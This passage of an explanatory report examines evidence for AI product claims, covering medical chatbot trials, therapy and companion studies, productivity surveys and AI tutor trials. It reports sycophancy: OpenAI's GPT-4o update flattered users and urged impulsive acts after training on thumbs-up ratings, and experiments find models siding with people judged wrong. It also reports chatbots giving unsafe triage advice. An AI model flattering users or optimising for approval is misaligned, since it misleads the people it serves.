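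| The participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

On average, results fell by about 26 points between the first stage and the second, mostly because the model did not get the information it needed. They fell by at least another 34 points between the model's suggestion and the participant's answer. A more knowledgeable model would not necessarily reduce this second loss.

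The researchers read 30 conversations to see how the first loss happened. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended to someone in Britain both a partial American telephone number and the Australian emergency line.

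In the most alarming example, two people with the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a kind of stroke), sent very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, explains that the advice differed because the first person had stressed how suddenly the headache began and the second had not mentioned this. The blog concedes that it may seem unfair to blame a chatbot for not having information it wasn't given, but notes that doctors learn to ask for it.

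The second loss came from how the models presented their suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the models' suggestions at random. Some relied on the models' tone, including one who explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

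Participants sometimes checked or corrected the model. One steered it away from its mistakes and reached the right answer. Another deliberately held back a symptom, then used it to test what the model had suggested.

### Whether cheaper tests would have predicted this

The researchers checked whether a company could have discovered the problem without recruiting participants. They took 236 questions about the same conditions as their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score on them with the results of the people who had used that model.

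Models' exam scores were largely uncorrelated with their users' accuracy on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. A company could not have reliably used the exam to find the conditions where its assistant's users did worst.

The researchers also repeated the trial with simulated patients, using GPT-4o to play the participant in 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients were right about the level of care or all ten were wrong, whereas real people given the same scenario and model disagreed. Scenarios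 where simulated patients did worse at choosing the level of care were only slightly harder for real people, and there was no relationship between the two groups' performance at naming conditions.

This was one prompt for one simulated patient, and Chang and colleagues did better after training their simulator on real conversations. But the prompt came from the most advanced published work on simulated medical interviews at the time, so a company using standard methods in 2024 would probably have got the same false reassurance.

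### How far the trial reaches

All three models were current in 2024 and are now old. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what models can do. The participants used a plain chat window built for the study, not a consumer product with its own health instructions.

The researchers also used written scenarios instead of studying people who were ill, to avoid putting anyone at risk. It is hard to say which way this affected the results. Someone with a real headache knows when it started and can answer follow-up questions that a written scenario doesn't cover. They also have more reason to take care than a participant paid £2.25, but they may be frightened or confused.

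The trial ended when participants submitted their answers, so it can't show whether anyone would have gone to hospital, or whether people get better at using a chatbot with practice. Earlier studies have a similar gap. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that surveys and experiments on chatbots for symptoms relied largely on what people said they intended to do, not on whether they followed the advice or sought care.

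Rebecca Payne, the lead doctor on the study, said in a University of Oxford press release that asking a chatbot about symptoms "can be dangerous". The example of the two headaches supports that. But people in the control group also underestimated how serious their scenarios were, so the trial does not show that chatbots made dangerous decisions more common.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

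Newer models working alone do better, but how much better depends on the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave six recent models 60 cases from an earlier study. With the original prompts, the models recommended an acceptable level of care 81.8% of the time. The Oxford study used different cases, so its 56.3% is not directly comparable.

On four cases that clearly needed an emergency department, the share of replies that recommended too little care ranged from 16.7% to 50%, depending on the wording and format of the case. When the description was sparse, more natural phrasing made the models more likely to recommend too little care. Four cases is a small sample, but a sparse description in everyday language is roughly what a chatbot gets from someone who doesn't know which symptoms matter.

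Hospital researchers similarly found that AI models were consistently worse at listing the possible explanations for a patient's symptoms than at giving the final diagnosis, in a test reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. The newest models did better than older ones, and most improved when they received laboratory results and scans, but this gap remained.

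Neither test involved patients. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who worked on the Oxford trial writes that studies of newer models "suggest the same problems remain", but does not name those studies. No published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford design with models from 2026.

The nearest thing to a replication took place in China. According to a trial record on Syfrah (2025), a site that republishes registry entries, researchers in Wuhan planned to enrol 6,360 adults and finished collecting data in July 2025, but the record contains no results. Each participant read one of 48 short cases, guessed the cause and the level of care needed, then used either DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. The first guess lets the researchers measure how much each tool changed people's minds, which the Oxford trial could not do.

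One of its rules could distort the comparison. The researchers exclude people who finish implausibly fast, but the limit is six minutes for the DeepSeek group and three minutes for the search group. Someone who copies the first answer they get and finishes in four minutes is removed if they used DeepSeek but kept if they used search. The rule may remove the most careless users of one tool and not the other. Readers of the eventual results should look for an analysis that includes everyone.

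Google has run larger studies of a possible remedy, which is to have the chatbot interview the user. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) reported on 13,917 people who described their own symptoms to a chatbot in the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot, all built on Google's Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four kept asking for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

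The researchers checked the lists against diagnoses that some participants said they had received from a health professional, and counted a list as accurate if its top five included that diagnosis. The versions that asked questions were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. Accuracy did not differ significantly between versions that followed the standard questions from medical training and those that chose their own.

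Doctors who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the chatbot, but they could not examine anyone or ask their own questions, which weakens the comparison. Fewer than 9% of participants reported a diagnosis, and people who get a diagnosis may differ from those who don't seek care.

These results suggest that a chatbot can reduce the first loss the Oxford team found, between the person and the model. They provide little evidence about the second, larger loss, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list rather than what readers concluded from it. Every group also used AI, so the study can't show whether people decided better than they would have with a search engine.

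Two other Google studies have the same limitation. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two chatbots in random order. Participants rated the one that asked for context more helpful than plain Gemini 2.5 Flash. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults either a plain chatbot or one of two versions that guided them through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians judged the guided conversations more comprehensive and about equally safe. People who had guided conversations were more likely to say they felt prepared and confident about what to ask. They answered the survey straight after the conversation, so the study did not measure whether their appointments went better.

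The gap between a model's knowledge and its users' decisions has therefore probably narrowed in one respect. Whether it has narrowed in the final decision, as the invented advertisement promises, remains untested. Even the models' advantage over unaided people may be modest. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about where to seek care. Language models alone were right 57.8% to 76% of the time, and ordinary people 47.3% to 62.4%. The ranges overlap, although most of those models are also now out of date.

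### Loneliness and therapy

To test claims that a chatbot relieves loneliness or distress, researchers use standard questionnaires about how people feel, usually before and after they use the product, because there are no correct answers to score. People's moods also change without the product, so such a study depends even more heavily on its comparator.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest early trial, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In it, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

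The chatbot's voice versions at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than the text version did, but this advantage shrank among the heaviest users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

Participants decided for themselves how long to chat, so that last result may reflect lonely people chatting more rather than heavy use making people lonely. The trial randomized only the kind of voice and conversation. Everyone in it had ChatGPT, so it can't show whether people were more or less lonely than they would have been without the product. The trial therefore can't support advertising that promises companionship or prove a critic's claim of harm.

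*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, while the others joined a waiting list and went without it.

Among people with depression, scores on a 27-point symptom scale fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. This difference is substantial and persisted at eight weeks. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot.

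Comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends to make it look more effective, though. The Therabot group had something new to do, knew they were getting treatment and probably expected it to work. People on a waiting list know that help is coming later and may put off looking for it elsewhere. Participants rated their relationship with Therabot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist, but the trial had no human-therapy group, so it can't show that Therabot works as well as a human therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety, which a company selling a cheap app might not do.

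### How the comparator changes the answer

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) compared a short session with an AI companion to several alternatives. People who talked to the companion felt less lonely afterwards than people who watched YouTube videos, and got about as much relief as people who talked to another person. A company could fairly claim that a few minutes with its companion relieves loneliness better than a few minutes of videos. It would need a much longer study to claim that the companion is as good as a friend, because friendship builds up over months and the person in the experiment was a stranger.

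*Althea* (2026) shows how far the result can swing. Its researchers enrolled 961 people to test whether a fact-checking chatbot helped them tell true claims from false ones. Some participants used one of two versions of the chatbot, some searched for themselves and some had no help. At a later follow-up, people who had used the version that gave summaries were right 57.5% of the time:

| Comparator | Accuracy at follow-up | Apparent benefit of the chatbot |
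|---|---|---|
| No help | 49.3% | +8.2 points |
| Searching for themselves | 77.1% | −19.6 points |

The result also depended on when accuracy was measured. Accuracy in the summary group fell by 18.8 points more than in the group with no help, which implies it started at about 85%. At that point the chatbot was ahead of both comparators. A company that stopped the study on the first day could have advertised a benefit over people's own searching, even though that benefit had reversed by the follow-up.

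The follow-up result needs some caution because only 45.8% of the people who searched for themselves returned for the follow-up, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. If the less careful searchers dropped out, the 77.1% is too high. The chatbot's real disadvantage would then be smaller, perhaps by a lot, but the comparison between the chatbot and no help would not change.

The right comparison group depends on who the advertisement is aimed at. Many people with depression get no therapy, and for them a waiting list is a reasonable comparison. A waiting list is the wrong comparison for an advertisement that invites people to replace their therapist. Similarly, a companion app might help a housebound woman who would otherwise spend the afternoon alone, but harm her neighbour if he starts skipping his weekly lunch club to talk to it.

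## Users' own reports of benefit

Asking users whether a product helps them is much cheaper than running a trial, and companies often advertise the answers. Microsoft advertised how many Copilot users "say they are more productive", a claim that the National Advertising Division rejected in May 2025.

### The Copilot decision

The 885 business users in Microsoft's survey rated their agreement with statements about Copilot on a five-point scale. Among those who had used it for three to six weeks, 67% said it made them more productive, compared with 70% among those who had used it for seven to ten weeks and 75% among those who had used it for longer.

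Microsoft argued, plausibly, that people must perceive a benefit before they will use a tool and gain from it. But people can also perceive a benefit that isn't there. The Division pointed out that users generally know Copilot is meant to make them productive, which may influence their answers.

The Division held that the advertisement made an objective claim about productivity because it gave exact percentages and time periods, even though the word "say" presented the claim as users' opinion. It recommended that Microsoft drop the line or disclose its basis. A line such as "In our survey, 75% of people who had used Copilot for more than ten weeks believed it made them more productive" would be closer to the evidence.

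During the inquiry, Microsoft permanently withdrew five other claims, including "Completing everyday tasks 29% faster", "Writing a first draft 43% faster" and a projected three-year return on investment of 112% to 457%. The Division therefore did not review them, and its decision is not evidence for or against them.

The Division upheld Microsoft's claims about summarising and drafting, even though the claims did not mention that Copilot could summarise only about 80,000 words at a time and rewrite only about 3,000. Few customers had complained about such limits, and system records showed that users rarely reached them, so the Division accepted that the limits made little practical difference. Customer feedback was useful here because the question was whether the limits bothered customers, and the system records were consistent with that feedback.

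Microsoft disagreed with the Division's conclusions about its phrasing but said it would follow the recommendations.

### How approval can rise when nobody changes their mind

On the page with the claim, Microsoft presents the rise from 67% to 75% as a sign that people need about 11 weeks to get the full value of Copilot. Users may well improve with practice, but the same rise could appear if people who dislike Copilot stop using it and no longer answer surveys about it.

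Suppose 1,000 people start using an assistant, and 670 of them agree that it makes them more productive. Nobody ever changes their mind, but some of the other 330 give up:

| Stage | People still using it | People who agree | Share who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 1,000 | 670 | 67% |
| After 43 have quit | 957 | 670 | 70% |
| After 107 have quit | 893 | 670 | 75% |

This example is hypothetical, and Microsoft has not published how many people stopped using Copilot. A company could rule out this explanation by surveying the same 1,000 people each time, including those who had quit. In the example, agreement would then stay at 67%.

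Microsoft's survey also left out people who gave up early, because it included only those with at least three weeks' use. Respondents were Microsoft employees and early users at other companies, who may have been more enthusiastic than the average office worker.

Chance could explain part of the rise too. If the three groups were equal in size, the margin of error on the eight-point difference would be about seven points, and the three-point difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance.

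*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, points out that a positively worded survey statement can record harm only as disagreement. Workers whom Copilot slows down and workers it doesn't affect would both disagree that it makes them more productive. A better question would ask whether it makes them more productive, less productive or neither.

### Expected, remembered and measured speed

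To find out how far people's impressions differ from their actual productivity, researchers have to measure both in the same people. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, did this in a randomised trial in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 software developers completed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

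Each developer listed tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used the equivalent of a coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average results correspond to these times:

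| Source of the figure | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before starting | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

Even after finishing the work, the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower.

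The measured result also relied on the developers' own reports of how long they spent on each task. They could apparently report this well enough, but they could not tell how long the same task would have taken without AI. Answering a question such as "Are you more productive with Copilot?" requires that comparison. Random assignment meant that the developers did not have to make it, because the researchers could compare the recorded times of the two sets of tasks.

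The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI's effect on speed. It tested early-2025 tools on a small group of experts who knew their projects extremely well. Becker and colleagues said at the time that AI might help in other settings, and that later models might speed up developers in the same setting.

People can also underestimate a benefit. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Freelance programmers who used it finished a simple, self-contained task 56% faster than those without it, but estimated their gain at about 35%. A buyer therefore cannot correct a company's survey results by subtracting a fixed amount for optimism.

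### The later METR studies

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, were more favourable to AI:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
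| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero change, so the second trial did not clearly show a benefit. But it probably understated the benefit, because more developers refused to take part in a study that would make them do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less incentive to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

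These refusals make the product look worse than it is, because the trial loses its most enthusiastic users. Users quitting Copilot has the opposite effect, because the dissatisfied ones drop out of the survey.

METR also found that time was getting harder to measure because some developers worked on another task while an AI agent finished the first. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but that its trial was very weak evidence of how much.

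A newer design avoids asking anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This could support a claim that the newer model is better for such work, but the design can't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

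### What a figure like "three times faster" can mean

Survey answers also depend on which benefit respondents are asked about. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and managers, how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answers were that AI made their work three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded.

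Both answers could be true. A researcher might use AI to make a chart in an hour when it would otherwise have taken two days, which nobody would have thought it worth. The work went many times faster, but the employer gained only a slightly useful chart. A company that advertised the threefold figure as a productivity gain would be choosing the more flattering of two measures.

METR had reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Seven respondents put the increase in value at tenfold or more in at least two answers. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the change. Its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

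Companies' surveys of their own staff have similar problems. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence for the report's argument, partly because of the survey's size and framing. Records of output don't depend on impressions, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) could attribute only part of one firm's doubled output to developers' own use of AI.

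### When ratings shape the product

Users' opinions can also change the product. This went wrong in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

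OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to produce more like the high-scoring ones. For this update, the company added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour and ratings with those of users with the old one. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company decided to trust the users' ratings over the testers' doubts.

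OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the model's hidden instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. In its first statement, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

An A/B test normally assigns users at random, so it has the comparison group that Microsoft's survey lacked. OpenAI's test still missed the problem because it measured whether people liked the replies. The invented health company could make the same mistake. A man with chest pain who hopes it is only indigestion may give a thumbs-up to a reassuring reply and a thumbs-down to one that tells him to call an ambulance. He rates the reply before he can know whether the advice was good. If the company trained its assistant on enough ratings like his, satisfaction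 could rise as the advice got worse.

### How people rate flattering answers

Later experiments have tested whether people prefer flattery and how it affects them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common flattery was among AI models. They gave 11 models posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

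The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those with the flattering chatbot were afterwards 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But across the three experiments, people rated flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

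A company that relied on these ratings would choose the flattering chatbot. It could then truthfully advertise that users preferred its relationship advice, even though the advice made them less likely to reconcile with people they had quarrelled with. This would be a poor result for most users, although some may have been right not to apologise.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people more apologetic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral comparison. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's view less.

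In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who discussed personal matters with a flattering chatbot found the conversations more helpful than those who used a neutral one. But they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity. Which chatbot people prefer is therefore a different question from which gives better advice, and many users seem to know this.

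However, people do not always reward more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. After participants said which way they were leaning, the researchers randomly assigned them to decide alone, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a chatbot instructed to be more flattering.

Even the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's first inclination than against it. Yet participants apparently learned something from it, since it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together and made their answers somewhat more accurate on tasks that had a correct answer. They rated the more flattering version as less useful and less enjoyable, and weaker evidence suggests they were less willing to use it again.

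The difference may be due to the subject, since people who describe a quarrel may want support, whereas people deciding how to invest have more reason to want information. The ordinary chatbot was also already flattering, so the extra flattery may have been too much. A company can't assume that higher ratings mean more benefit, or less, without measuring both for its own product.

### Claims that users' reports can prove

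For some claims, users' reports are the best evidence. If a company says that people enjoy its assistant, find it easy to use or prefer it to a rival, it has to ask them. It also has to ask them about loneliness or worry, which outsiders cannot observe directly, but it still needs a comparator to claim that its product reduced these feelings.

Preferences are more convincing when people have something at stake. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because respondents didn't have to give up any salary and partly because employers, not workers, receive much of the benefit. It suggests that a future survey should take AI away from some respondents for a month. Conlon and Schwardmann gave participants a reason to answer honestly when asked whether they would use the same chatbot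 again.

Companies can also use complaints to find faults. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, so the conversations that receive one are worth reading. But the health company could not conclude from a small number of complaints that its assistant was safe, since a woman it wrongly advised to stay at home may never learn that the advice was bad.

To make an honest claim about users' experience, the health company could survey everyone it gave the assistant to, including those who deleted it, and include "it made things worse" as a possible answer. It might then advertise: "We gave our assistant to 1,000 people over 65, and 640 told us they felt less worried about when to see a doctor." If it printed this beneath "Our assistant helps older adults decide when to see a doctor", readers could reasonably take the survey as proof that the assistant leads to better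 decisions. The company would then still need its trial, because customer surveys alone cannot support a health claim under the FTC staff's guidance.

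## Trials and records from real deployments

The health company's trial would use written cases, so even a good result would not show what older adults do about their own symptoms. A field trial gives people a product where they would normally use it, such as a classroom, a clinic or an office, and measures how many choose to use it and what happens.

### Three tutor trials

Three trials published in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary classes and reached different answers. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers secondary schools in Sierra Leone, Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) covers middle schools in Tennessee, and Liu, Sweet and colleagues' *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* covers the University of Maryland:

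| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 aged 13 and over | Pupils behind in mathematics at 18 schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Tutor | Gemini's Guided Learning | Khan Academy with Khanmigo | The university's own assistant, built on GPT-4o |
| What chance decided | Which of 48 classrooms used it | Which year groups in each school used it | Which of 30 instructors offered it |
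| Comparator | Usual mathematics lessons | Usual remedial lessons, often with other software | Usual courses |
| Measure | A specially written test | The district's regular tests over two years | Final grades after one term |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 in sections of the same course |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves an average student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 60% of students. A gain of 0.07 moves the same student ahead of 53%, and a loss of 0.37 leaves the student ahead of 36%. All these effects count everyone assigned to the tutor, including students who ignored it.

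### Sierra Leone: a gain from a whole package

Teachers in Sierra Leone used Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. They set the goals and wrote the opening prompts. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. About 69% of these pupils reached the 12 hours of use that the researchers had requested.

Google ran the trial with Fab AI, an education technology organisation. Google's charitable arm and the Gates Foundation paid for it. Google therefore had an interest in the result, but the team published its plan in advance, and an outside consultancy, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

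The result is less precise than 1,763 pupils might suggest, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils in one classroom share a teacher and many of the same interruptions, so their results tend to move together, and each extra pupil adds less information than a pupil from a new classroom would. When researchers assign groups of $m$ people, they multiply the number of participants they need by roughly:

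$1 + (m - 1)\rho$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the variation in results that lies between groups. If the health company gave its assistant to whole retirement communities, with 20 participants in each and a $\rho$ of 0.02, it would need 1.38 times as many participants, or about 6,700 instead of 4,860.

Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, a post on its Africa blog, presents the gain as "1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress". A reader could easily conclude that eight weeks with Gemini can replace more than a year of school. The figure is large because the conversion uses typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, which works out at only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. The conversion also leaves out the trial's uncertainty. Across the whole confidence interval, the gain could be anything from about six weeks to more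 than three years.

Pupils who started further ahead gained more, by about 0.2 for each standard deviation. If that relationship is linear, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 and one who started one below gained about 0.06. The average result could therefore support a claim about these classes as a whole, but would be poor support for a promise to "every student".

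The trial also tested more than Gemini, because the comparison classes had no tablets, no paired work with a chatbot and no lessons planned around one, although their teachers attended the same training. Google and Fab AI acknowledge this and call the teachers' contribution essential. Google also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the final three weeks. The result applies to a product that Google keeps updating, but it does not show how much either version contributed.

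### Tennessee: a gain without much tutoring

In Tennessee, the tutor was Khanmigo, which gives hints and questions instead of answers. Pupils could open it with one click while practising on Khan Academy during daily remedial sessions. The Smith Richardson Foundation, two Canadian research councils and the research centre J-PAL paid for the study. Khan Academy supplied usage data and advice on the platform.

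The pupils did a little better than those in the comparison year groups, but Oreopoulos and Low doubt that the AI was the reason. Earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo found about the same gain per hour of practice. Message records from the second year also show that pupils used the tutor little. Although 96% tried it, the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions that included a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and most of the rest were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

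Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, quotes Oreopoulos saying that the technology is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way". Other AI tutors have the same problem. In Robinson, Gormley and colleagues' *Access is Not Enough*, nearly half of the primary-school pupils left to use an AI reading tutor on their own never used it, although their schools had set aside time for it.

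In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder emphasizes the larger estimate from the Tennessee trial, 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. That estimate is useful to a parent who wants to know what a pupil might gain by taking part all year, but 0.06 to 0.08 is more relevant to a district deciding whether to buy the program for everyone, because some of its pupils will leave the remedial sessions or practise less. Neither figure shows what Khanmigo added to the practice exercises.

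To measure what AI adds, a trial has to compare the same software with and without it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with more than 6,000 pupils in one district. The most encouraging result on a delayed test came when the AI was part of a program that also required pupils to master each exercise before moving on. Even that gain was only marginally significant, so the AI may help, but its contribution is uncertain.

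### Maryland: a loss that is hard to explain

The provost of the University of Maryland asked for a trial before giving the university's AI assistant to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*. She also co-wrote the paper. The university was testing its own product and had no obvious reason to want a bad result.

Grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations in sections of the same course. Across all courses the fall was 0.29, which was not significant at the 5% level. Recorded participation in online activities fell by 0.90. The estimated fall in grades was more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to university.

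The size of these losses is puzzling, given how few students used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, quotes the paper's finding that only about 15% of students with access ever tried it. If the assistant affected only those who used it, and the same share used it in the sections that produced the 0.37 figure, each user would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class.

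The assistant may also have affected students who never opened it. For example, their instructors may have relied on it and set fewer online quizzes, which would also reduce recorded participation. The result could also be due to chance, since with only 30 instructors, a few strict graders in one group could shift the average. The trial is a good reason not to assume that access is harmless, but it gives weak evidence about the effects on students who study with an AI tutor. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode, which guides students towards an answer. The others left it in the default mode, which answers directly.

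### Does "AI tutoring helps students" survive?

A fourth trial reached the opposite conclusion from Maryland's. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Some made tutors that set practice questions, and others made simulated business managers for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned some classes to get their tools immediately and others to wait.

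The researchers measured how exam scores changed from earlier years in classes with AI, then subtracted the change in classes still waiting for it, a method called difference-in-differences. If scores rose by five points in classes with AI and two points in the others, the estimated effect would be three points. This method accounts for lasting differences between instructors, such as strict grading. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations when each class counted equally and 0.32 when each student did. The exams were mostly on paper and supervised, so students generally could not have had an AI write their answers.

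The results may be biased because instructors removed the scores of students in AI classes who did not agree to share their data, on average about a fifth of the students. If those students scored half a standard deviation below their classmates, leaving them out would have raised the average by about 0.1 standard deviations. This could account for some of the gain but probably not all of it.

Li and colleagues credit the instructors' freedom to design their own tools. They may be right, but Maryland's instructors also had some control over the course materials and the mode, both of which they chose. The two trials differed in their tools, their measures and probably in how much students used the AI, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

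The advertising claim "AI tutoring helps students" is therefore too broad. It would have to be true of the Maryland assistant as well as Gemini in Sierra Leone, and it would attribute to Khanmigo gains that may have come from ordinary practice. A narrower claim is easier to defend: "In 12 schools in Sierra Leone, classes that used Gemini in teacher-led lessons made more progress in mathematics than classes that did not." The claim should specify the schools, the lessons and the comparison because the benefit may depend on them.

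Evidence that a tutor helps students is weaker when many of them miss the final test. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial of a science tutor in British schools, 929 students took the first test but only 644 took the last. The tutor group did better by 0.33 standard deviations. However, a third of the comparison group missed the last test, against 28% of the tutor group, and the students who left may have differed from those who stayed.

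### Better notes and the same recovery

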